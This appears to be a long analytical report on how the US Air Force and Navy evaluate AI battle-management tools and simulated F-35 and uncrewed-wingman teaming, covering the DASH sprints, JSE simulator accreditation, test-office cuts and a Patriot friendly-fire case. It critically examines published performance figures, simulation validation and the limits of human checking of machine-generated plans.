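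The same caution applies to the only figure from MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia recalls that a week earlier the crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but with the tool they completed five or six. By then they also had another week's experience, and Sochia was describing only one crew. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way, though early trends matched the previous sprints.

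### How fast is sixteen times faster?

The published figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, recalls that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, the software was about 120 times faster to respond and about 400 times faster per plan, but it produced only about three times as many plans.

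Ohlund, however, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) also quotes a battle manager who put the baseline at about ten minutes. A sixteen-fold speedup would cut 16 minutes to one, which might be how long a crew took to read the list and choose, but Ohlund attributed the figure to the machines' recommendations. The tools were clearly fast, but it is uncertain how much sooner crews reached decisions with them, which is what would matter in a battle.

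General Claude also said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the general's example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. This mistake is easy to miss because the weapon, aircraft and target can all suit each other on a clear day.

About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. That prediction may well be right, but it concerns problems the developers had already seen, and new problems could expose a different omission in the algorithm.

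### The best machine and the typical human

DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported the DASH 3 comparison that attracted the most attention. The tools took under a minute, while the crews typically took about 19 minutes. The 97% figure was for "the best in machine-class solutions", while the 48% figure was for human performance in general.

Picking the best of several tools after seeing their scores makes machines look better than they are, even if the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced a viable plan 85% of the time and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93% by luck alone. There would be a 29% chance of at least one tool scoring 97% or more.

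Luck of this size can't explain a 49-point gap. But the other tools may have been much worse than the best one, and the Air Force has not published their scores. A fair comparison would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. The best tool's score is still useful to a buyer, who would choose the best product, if the tool scores as well in a second experiment.

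The winning tool also had human help that isn't counted in the minute it took to answer. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), both the crews and the tools received about 20 pages of briefing documents, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile performance. The company behind the 97% result had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text so that its software could use them. Much of this work might need doing only once, but in a war the briefing changes daily, and somebody would have to prepare each new version.

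Most crew members had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and the organisers deliberately kept the crews under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that, unlike the computer, people often forgot or misremembered the new material under pressure.

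That is a real advantage of the software, and testing with unfamiliar problems was reasonable if battle managers will face them in the next war. A battle manager in DASH 2 admitted lacking the training to fully use other services' equipment, so 48% may be a realistic estimate of how today's crews would do on such problems. It doesn't show how well a joint staff with specialists from each service would do, which is the obvious alternative to buying the software.

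The comparison doesn't include crews using the tools. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 did compare people alone with people and machines together, but the published speeds and quantities describe the machines' output. DASH 3's 97% is also a machine's result. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. A team could have scored higher than the tool if the crew repaired such plans, but no better or even lower if the crew replaced good plans with their own ideas or approved bad ones.

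### Who decides that a plan is viable

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its public accounts name no outside evaluators and don't define "viable and tactically valid", so judges could reasonably differ. In the example of the late bomber, one judge might reject a plan that left the aircraft exposed for five minutes, while another might accept the risk because the target was important.

A benchmark from the company Scale AI gives some idea of how much military planners disagree. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave language models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before proposing courses of action. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers. Four qualified planners graded a sample, and their agreement, corrected for chance,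 was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The general formula is:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each pass half of all plans at random would agree 50% of the time. At 0.42 they would agree 71% of the time and give opposite verdicts on the other 29% of plans. The DASH judges may have agreed more often, since checking whether a bomber has enough fuel is easier than checking whether a staff has understood a political crisis. The Air Force could settle this by having several people score the same plans without knowing which came from a machine, and publishing how often they agreed.

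The best model in MA-Bench met 62% of the requirements. This is compatible with the 97%, because the task was different and a plan can be viable without covering everything an expert would want. The kinds of failure are more relevant than the score. At least 60% of failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were outright wrong or unsupported content. Models met 58% of the requirements whose answers appeared in a single document, but only 33% of those that needed a judgement not stated in any document.

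The choice of an infrared weapon for a cloudy day also resulted from an omission. A judge looking for mistakes in a fluent plan may overlook what is missing, so a checklist written in advance is safer than a general impression. People also leave things out, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written answers for comparison, so their benchmark can't show whether people leave out less.

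### Weather, secrets and invented facts

The DASH 3 simulation did not fully model the weather, and white-cell staff announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that crews had to discuss such events and find ways around them. This approach is a better test of whether a plan can withstand an unexpected event than of whether a tool will check the cloud cover over a target without prompting.

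This gap matters because weather had caused the best-documented machine errors of the earlier sprints. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that Finney said some outputs were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables, which a person would consider automatically. The improvement in DASH 3 may therefore be due partly to better software and partly to a simulation that seldom tested the known weakness. Ohlund said the team intended to include weather data in future.

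Because the sprints were unclassified, companies and Canadian and British crews could join quickly, whereas getting new software approved for a classified network can take months. But everyone had to work with approximate data on weapons and sensors. The crews lost some of the advantage of knowing their real equipment, and the tools didn't have to handle the messy data found on real networks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, named incompatible data formats among the toughest problems. A tool that scored 97% on carefully cleaned data might do much worse without that preparation.

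Ohlund also said that the team "didn't observe hallucinations", cases in which an AI system invents facts or gives irrelevant answers. The organisers monitored the outputs, and the developers had designed their tools to reduce the risk. The result is believable because a tool that draws on a fixed set of checked documents is less likely to invent a missile's range. The strength of the evidence depends on how many plans people checked and how closely.

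If reviewers check 100 plans thoroughly and find no invented facts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they would notice only half of the inventions, it could be as high as 6%. The organisers could estimate how many the reviewers miss by inserting some false facts, such as a tanker that doesn't exist, and counting how many they find.

The organisers would also need a fixed definition of "hallucination". The War Zone described DASH 2's errors as hallucinations in its headline, but a plan that ignores cloud cover doesn't necessarily contain invented information. If the term covers only invented information, a tool could produce many unworkable plans without a single hallucination.

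### The case for building tools in two weeks

The organisers argue that developers learn more from a few days beside a battle manager than from a long written specification. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the host squadron's director of operations, said companies used to arrive with finished products that fell short of what the Air Force needed. In Las Vegas, developers can ask what a codename means, watch a tool miss a message, and fix the tool before the next run. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force laboratory's part in MASH and had earlier studied teamwork on the IMPACT station, reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week.

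Schultz also says the sprints are meant to find out what the Air Force should ask companies to build, unlike tests, which people enter "expecting to pass". By that standard, the sprints have done well even if the 97% turns out to be too high, because they exposed the need for weather data and better-organised messages at little cost. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operations.

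The same closeness makes the scores less reliable as predictions. Developers try their software on battles that resemble the final one, so they can tune it to that kind of battle without noticing. In MASH the battle managers were both "expert evaluators" and co-designers, and people tend to rate a tool more generously when it contains their own suggestions. New developers, new crews and a new scenario would remove these advantages, but progress in the second week would probably be slower.

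MASH also tested whether tools from different teams could work together. Each run connected three tools through an "orchestrator", a program from the Air Force laboratory that passes data from one tool to the next. The government owns the orchestrator, so the Air Force can replace one company's product without rebuilding the rest. That should keep prices down and help the Air Force adopt better tools quickly.

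But a chain of good tools can still give bad results. If three tools each make a sound decision 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated and uncorrected, all three decisions will be sound about 91% of the time. For all 13 battle management decisions, the figure falls to about 67%. People who check the intermediate results can raise it, though this slows the process somewhat.

If all seven teams offered a tool for each of the three decisions, the Air Force could also chain tools from three different teams in 210 ways. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that outputs which are valid separately may conflict when combined. One tool might choose the bomber on the assumption that a tanker is free, while the next assigns the tanker to another mission. They also point out that agents which keep a memory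 change as they work, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody updates the software.

The organisers want to move the tools quickly from Las Vegas to real command centres. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) says the July 2026 sprint took place in an unclassified setting, with an architecture intended to move securely to classified networks. In Henley's article of the same title, Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth says the team built the framework for this move from the start. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulated battle. New software also measured each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools. These measurements could eventually supply the missing comparison.

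Moving the software securely is mostly an engineering problem. But tests in an unclassified office can't show whether its plans would remain as good with real weapon data, real message traffic and an enemy who feeds it false information.

### Checking at machine speed

Ohlund describes two roles for people. A human "in the loop" helps to build the options, while a human "on the loop" receives options that the computer has already sorted and makes the final decision. Finney said that a human would always make that decision. In both roles, then, the speed of the team depends on checking as well as computing:

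time to a checked decision = time to generate plans + (number of plans checked × time to check each)

By General Claude's figure, the software produces ten plans in eight seconds. If a battle manager needs two minutes to check each plan, a crew that checks only the first would decide in just over two minutes, more than seven times as fast as the 16 minutes people needed without the software. Checking all ten would take about 20 minutes, longer than without the software. Making the software ten times faster would save only about seven seconds in either case, so making plans easier to check would help more.

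Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. The tools ranked the solutions so that nobody had to read about 300 for each problem. Ranking works well if the errors are unrelated. For example, with 30% of the options flawed at random, the top three would all be flawed less than 3% of the time. But a tool that ignores clouds could put an infrared weapon in all three places on an overcast day, leaving the crew no real choice.

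In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress about the problem of checking AI recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the argument that people who make the final decision often lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adds that time pressure strengthens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and disregard contrary evidence.

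At a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf watched a team of staff officers ask an AI system for a plan early in the game (*AI Command and Staff*, 2026). The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The system also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model might not have made that mistake, but a better model would not by itself stop people from deferring to it.

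General Cropsey's answer is to keep each use of AI narrow, so that people still have a good sense of what the result should look like. Splitting battle management into 13 decisions fits this approach, and a battle manager can probably tell at a glance that a fighter lacks the range for a mission. But the sprints increasingly use the tools for problems outside the crews' training. An officer who doesn't know what a satellite can do benefits most from software that suggests using one, but is also the least able to notice that the satellite will be on the wrong side of the Earth.

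The Air Force could measure this in a future sprint by mixing flawed plans with good ones, as the IMPACT experiments did, and counting how many of each the crews approved. Some flaws should fall within the crews' speciality and others outside it. Giving some crews one minute to decide and others ten would show how much of the software's speed they can use while still catching its mistakes.

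## The Joint Simulation Environment and the rules for using simulation as test evidence

The Air Force judged the DASH tools itself, using criteria it has not published. Stricter rules apply when a simulation is used as evidence for buying a major weapon. The best-documented case is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a US Navy simulator where pilots flew a large part of the F-35 fighter's operational test, which examines whether a weapon works for typical military users in realistic combat conditions. F-35 pilots have since used the JSE to direct uncrewed wingmen. But officials accredited the JSE for testing one crewed aircraft, which doesn't show it can predict how well a pilot and several agents will work together.

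### The F-35's software in a simulated war

At Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, pilots sit in cockpit simulators surrounded by domed screens. The F-35's own software runs inside a model called F-35 In-A-Box, so the cockpit should react to simulated sensors much as the real aircraft reacts to real ones. The rest of the battlespace is digital terrain, weapons, aircraft and missile sites. Networked cockpits let several pilots fly the same mission, and human threat operators play on the enemy's side, so the enemy isn't limited to a script.

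In 2020 the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), called the JSE the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, apart from real combat against a major military power. Test ranges have transmitters that imitate modern air-defence radars, but the F-35 test had only 16. The ranges also lacked the newest threats and could not present as many threats as a pilot would meet in a major war.

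The test plan therefore put 64 missions in the simulator, or 42% of the required missions. Pilots defended airspace against enemy aircraft in 11 of them, defended against cruise missiles in 22, and attacked through enemy fighters and air defences in 31. They flew the other missions, about 88 if the percentage is exact, in real aircraft over test ranges.

### Nearly six years late

The F-35 programme originally planned to have the JSE working by the end of 2017. In 2020 DOT&E expected the trials in the second half of 2021. A year later DOT&E reported that the programme had no date for the trials because engineers were still checking the simulator. Contract problems had caused some of the delay. Models that did not interact properly also caused delay, and during the pandemic the separate teams responsible for them could not travel to fix the faults together.

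In late 2022 the F-35's operational test team proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls a "non-traditional" approach. The test team joined the group collecting evidence for accreditation and took over management of the JSE programme. On 1 September 2023 an executive committee accredited the simulator for the F-35 test, with limitations. Pilots finished the last of the 64 trials on 21 September, according to Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023).

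The arrangement brought people with flight-test experience into the work and evidently sped it up. It also meant that the team helping to establish whether the simulator was good enough needed it to finish its own test. DOT&E provided an outside check. Its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers 2023, records that the models of the F-35, the battlespace, and other friendly and enemy forces had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began. DOT&E examined the measures for limiting their effects and concluded that the test would still be adequate.

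By the end of that month, the manufacturer had produced 628 F-35s for the US forces. Approval for full-rate production followed in March 2024. The simulated missions came too late to influence the first several hundred purchases, but they could inform later ones.

Accreditation also has to keep up with changes to the aircraft's software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, describes plans to accredit a model of the next F-35 software version in early fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026. Engineers began installing that model at Patuxent River in August 2024, so the process would take more than two years. A second site at Nellis in Nevada, designed for up to 12 F-35 and 4 F-22 cockpits, would follow in the summer of 2027. DOT&E judged that the programme had paid for too few future updates of the model to cover every planned release of the aircraft's software.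 The simulator could then be running an older version than the aircraft.

### Three questions about one radar

Official rules divide the approval of a simulation into verification, validation and accreditation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines each term, and in plain language they ask:

- Verification: does the program do what its designers specified?
- Validation: how closely does it match the real world, for the purpose in question?
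- Accreditation: are its results acceptable for that purpose?

A simulated radar shows why one answer cannot stand in for another. In the simplest textbook model, the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

detection range = constant × (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Suppose the radar should detect an aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre at 100 km. An aircraft with a sixteenth of that cross-section should be detectable at 50 km, because the fourth root of one-sixteenth is one-half. To verify the program, an engineer enters the smaller cross-section and checks that the answer is 50 km. If a programmer had typed a square root by mistake, the answer would be 25 km, and the engineer could find the error without using a real radar.

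Validation needs the real radar. Suppose a test team repeatedly flies an aircraft of the smaller size towards it. The radar detects the aircraft at 47 km on average when it flies high, but at only 30 km when it flies low with hills in the background. The program still follows its specification perfectly, but its predictions are fairly accurate for high flights and badly wrong for low ones.

Whether a 3 km error at high altitude is acceptable depends on the use. It would hardly matter for teaching pilots to plan a route around the radar. But suppose a test is meant to show whether a pilot with a 48 km missile can fire before the radar detects the aircraft. In reality the pilot has 1 km to spare, whereas in the simulation the radar always detects the aircraft first. An official could reasonably accredit the model for teaching route planning but not for this test.

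The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains two rules that protect this process. First, the accrediting organisation must set its criteria, including how much uncertainty it will accept, at the beginning. Otherwise a team under pressure might measure an error of 3 km and then decide that 3 km is acceptable. The second rule forbids validating a model with the data used to build or adjust it. If engineers adjust the radar model until it gives 47 km, its agreement with the original flights is not evidence that it is accurate, and they need new flights to validate it.

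Accurate models can also produce wrong results when combined. Suppose engineers validated a missile model using position updates every second, but the radar model reports an aircraft's position only every ten seconds. The simulated missile then steers towards old positions and misses far too often. DOT&E guidance therefore treats the behaviour of the whole simulation as more important than the validation of every component. According to DOT&E, in October 2022 the accrediting authority rated 74% of the JSE's component packages as likely to pass, but engineers were still checking whether the models interacted correctly.

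### Comparing the JSE with real flights

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2022) helped the Navy compare JSE results with data from live flights. Its researchers examined individual F-35 systems and sensor fusion, which combines information from the aircraft's sensors into one picture. Flight data contain more noise than simulated data, so the researchers needed methods to separate real disagreements between the two from measurement scatter.

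These comparisons could cover only what the test ranges could reproduce. The F-35 programme needed the JSE to simulate missions against dense formations of modern threats, which the ranges lacked, so nobody could fly a complete mission of that kind to validate the simulator.

The 2024 manual, which came out after the F-35 trials, allows several partial solutions. Engineers can validate parts of a model separately and then check the connections between them. They can also use well-established physics to extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. For the radar, the fourth-root law gives them a reason to trust a prediction about a somewhat smaller aircraft, but no comparable law predicts when an enemy commander will switch a radar off to avoid attack. Under the manual, missing live data may sometimes prevent accreditation.

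DOT&E warned in 2020 that without accurate flight data, the JSE might misrepresent the F-35 and mislead the people who relied on it. The flight comparisons partly address that concern, but they give more reason to trust the simulated sensors than the simulated outcome of a large battle, which depends on many sensors, weapons and decisions at once.

### A valid aircraft and an untested team

In an experiment on teamwork in the JSE, the behaviour of the pilots still needs validation even though the pilots are real, because they react to the wingmen, communication links and controls that the simulator gives them. If these differ from the real ones, the pilots may behave differently too.

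Suppose a pilot orders a wingman to wait 60 km from the radar in the earlier example. In the simulator, the wingman confirms the order at once and stops where it should. In the air, the confirmation gets lost. The pilot looks down to check, sends the order again, and meanwhile misses a warning about an enemy fighter. Even if the models of the radar and both aircraft were perfect, the simulation would overstate the team's chance of success.

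Validating the simulation of teamwork would require measurements of the team. Experimenters could record how long pilots take to give an order, how often they choose the wrong wingman, and how soon they notice that a wingman has disobeyed. They would compare results from the simulator with those from live flights. Half of the pilots would fly live first, and some missions would include harmless faults. The experimenters would set the criteria for agreement beforehand, for example that the average time to notice a disobedient wingman must match to within one second.

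### Wingmen by tablet

The Navy's demonstration came close to the kind of team such a comparison would study. Fletcher, writing for Defense News, reported in January 2026 that F-35 pilots in the JSE had used touchscreen tablets to control several Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed wingmen US forces are developing. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*, the Navy's own account, describes missions against complex threats with precision-guided missiles. It presents the event as evidence that simulation can help develop tactics for such teams.

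The demonstration supports that modest conclusion. Pilots can try a formation, lose two wingmen and try a different formation the same afternoon. But neither account gives the number of pilots or wingmen, the success rate, or any measure of workload. Neither specifies whether the wingmen ran software intended for real aircraft or followed a script.

Live flights have tested parts of the same idea, mostly with the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone that stands in for future wingmen.

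| Event | Pilot's aircraft | Wingmen | Reported controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSE, announced January 2026 | Simulated F-35 | Several, simulated | Tablet |
| Nevada, October 2025 | F-22 in flight | One MQ-20 in flight | Tablet |
| Edwards, February 2026 | F-22 in flight | One MQ-20 in flight | Software on the F-22 and a pilot interface called Bashi |
| Edwards, 2026 | F-35 on the ground | One MQ-20 in flight | Bashi tablet |
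| October 2026 | F-22 in flight | One YFQ-44A in flight | High-level commands, equipment not disclosed |

In the February flight, the MQ-20 followed waypoints, flew patrol patterns and carried out simulated attacks on the F-22 pilot's orders. Air Force Times took this account from a press release by the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics. In the test with the grounded F-35, the drone flew for three and a half hours and received orders over real radio links, including some beyond the line of sight, according to Airforce Technology.

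The pilot in the grounded F-35 had a real drone and real communications but didn't have to fly. In the JSE, pilots flew and fought, but the drones and links were simulated. Success in both events doesn't show that a pilot can control a real drone while flying and fighting, because problems may arise only when the pilot needs to check the drone's status and watch the enemy at the same moment.

The October 2026 flight came closer to that combination. An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the aircraft designed for the CCA programme. The YFQ-44A's software turned broad tactical commands into manoeuvres and simulated combat. Airforce Technology notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the autonomy software. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how busy the pilot was.

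All the live flights in the table also used a single wingman. Fletcher mentions that Air Force pilots worked with two XQ-58A drones over Florida in 2025, but even two may demand much less of a pilot than the "multiple" aircraft of the JSE. Suppose each wingman needs an order every 30 seconds, and each order takes four seconds of looking at a tablet. The pilot would then spend 13% of the time looking at the tablet with one wingman and 53% with four. Commands that last longer, like the plays in IMPACT, would reduce these figures, but a live test with one wingman could still fail to reach the point at which the pilot runs out of time.

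### The tablet as a test of transfer

Engineers can add a tablet to an aircraft quickly because they don't have to redesign the cockpit, but pilots may struggle to use it in combat. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, citing The War Zone, reports that General Atomics' vice president of advanced programmes admitted it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons. This is one executive's judgement, not a measurement, but the company paid for the October 2025 tablet flight itself and had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

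Using a tablet is likely to be harder in the air than in a dome simulator. In a 5 g turn, a half-kilogram tablet feels as heavy as 2.5 kg, and the pilot's arm feels five times as heavy as normal. Sunlight can make the screen hard to read. At 500 knots, the aircraft covers about a kilometre while the pilot looks down for four seconds. A simulator fixed to the floor can reproduce the lost attention but not the sustained g-forces of a turn.

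The tablet would therefore be a useful test of whether JSE results transfer to flight. If pilots made many errors and looked down for too long both in the simulator and in flight, the simulator would have revealed the problem before anyone had to fly. If the simulated missions went smoothly and the flights did not, the JSE would lack something that matters for this task, such as acceleration or fear of a collision. The public accounts of the demonstration contain no data showing which happened.

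Comparing two sets of controls would be more informative still. Pilots could use the tablet and controls built into the cockpit, in varied order, both in the JSE and in flight. As with OFFSET's launch plans, the simulator would only have to rank the two correctly.

According to SlashGear, the February 2026 flight already used software on the F-22 and the Bashi interface instead of the tablet. But the account of the grounded F-35 describes Bashi as a tablet, so the F-22 pilot may still have used one, with different software behind it. The change therefore doesn't prove that engineers have solved the problem.

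### What testers must measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of systems with AI, requires testers to evaluate how people and machines work together. This includes whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Operational tests must also use trained operators, so student crews like those at Arizona State would not be enough.

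The manual uses some terms loosely, however. It uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, not the demands on the person. A tester could report that one pilot handled four wingmen but not record how close that pilot was to overload.

The manual's section on simulation leaves a larger gap because it doesn't explicitly require testers to compare the pilot's behaviour in the simulation with real behaviour. It tells them to focus accreditation on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and its environment. The manual elsewhere counts the human as part of the system, so a careful tester could include the pilot's behaviour in the comparison. But another tester could validate only the aircraft, sensors and weather and reasonably claim to have followed the instruction.

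The Pentagon's AI manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until suitable test procedures mature. Reinforcement learning is the method behind the leading AlphaDogfight agents and much of the work on learned fighter pilots, and generative AI includes language models. The manual therefore leaves out some of the agents whose behaviour is hardest to predict, although the general rules on operational testing still apply to them.

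The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on testing in 2025. The *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* covers developing, using and accrediting simulations. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends combining live, virtual and constructive tests, using stand-in vehicles, and testing with adversaries who try to make the system fail. Its summary describes the models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

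That admission matters because testers need a criterion to accredit a simulation. They can judge whether a 3 km error in a simulated radar is too large, but they have no agreed unit for how far simulated teamwork differs from real teamwork. The second guidebook is also limited to autonomous systems that act physically, which leaves out decision aids such as the DASH planning tools.

### How much to fly

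A strong argument for more simulated testing is the number of missions it allows. NAVAIR states that pilots can fly more missions in the JSE in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. The F-35 team completed its 64 simulated missions within about three weeks of accreditation, while the open-air missions ran from 2018 to 2020. In simulation, testers can also repeat exactly the same wingman failure with 30 pilots, explore dangerous failures without risking anyone, and include enemy weapons that no range has.

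The number of aircraft to test will grow too. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready uncrewed wingmen by 2032, as part of a planned fleet of 1,000. If developers change the agents' software every few weeks, testers can repeat the simulated missions after each change, but not a long series of live flights.

However, running more simulated missions does not correct an error that all of them share. Manual 5000.102 separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more results, from systematic uncertainty, which stays the same. Suppose teams of pilots and wingmen succeed in 900 of 1,000 simulated missions. If the missions are independent, the statistical range is about 88% to 92%. But if the simulated links are too reliable and raise the success rate by ten points, the true rate is 80%, and another 10,000 runs would narrow the range but leave it centered near 90%.

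Live missions can reveal this kind of error, but a small number of them often won't. If 16 of 20 live missions succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, a range that includes the simulator's 90%. Testers would need roughly a hundred live missions for a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and even then they would probably miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand missions.

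Live flights are therefore more useful if testers record what happens during each mission as well as whether it succeeds. Twenty flights with ten orders each would provide 200 response times. Even though times from the same pilot are not independent, testers would learn much more from them than from 20 wins and losses. If response times in flight matched those in the simulator, testers would have more reason to trust the many simulated missions that cannot be flown live.

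One reasonable approach is to run most of the missions in the JSE and choose live flights that check its weakest assumptions. For wingmen, these probably include assumptions about the communication links, the pilot's attention during hard manoeuvres, and the behaviour of the real autonomy software. Someone outside the programme should help choose the flights, because managers who are behind schedule have a reason to pick easy ones.

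### Fewer people to check

DOT&E has that role for the largest programmes. It must review plans for validating simulations and independently analyse the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his reasoning that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid fielding of weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, then lost all its work for DOT&E, as CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported.

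*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects of the cuts. The testing office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and then recovered to 45, while the number of programmes it oversaw had dropped from 265 to 173, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office therefore went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in kinds of warfare they did not know well.

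GAO concluded that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can examine weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". Simulated teamwork is a likely place for such shortfalls, because testers have no settled measures for it and must depend more on expert judgement. Still, some of the old oversight may have been unnecessary, and the JSE's history shows that delay also causes harm.

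In August 2026 two members of Congress protested that DOT&E had removed its annual reports from public view. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish the reports online. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official says foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That risk is real, but the office could remove sensitive details without withdrawing whole reports. The public record of the JSE's delays and its 65 deficiencies comes mostly from those reports. If they stay restricted, outsiders may never learn how many known faults remain when officials accredit the next F-35 model, or whether anyone has compared its simulated wingmen with real ones.

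## Patriot and automatic collision avoidance: what operations showed after testing

Test policy is meant to find faults before a weapon enters service. Two automated systems with long service records show what can still happen after testing. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, and its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots.

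### How Patriot picks a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch the radar picture. Software calculates the height, speed and path of each object and marks it on the screen with a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

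John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Friendly aircraft do fly in the lower airspace that Patriot covers, and at first the army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That instruction changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement.

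### One minute over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry, which had access to the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from Britain and the United States.

The pilot had just begun to descend. Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they fly, and the descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have.

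The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the object an encrypted friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The object was a Tornado aircraft whose transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning reached the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

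The crew also couldn't easily ask anyone. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that software was acting alone.

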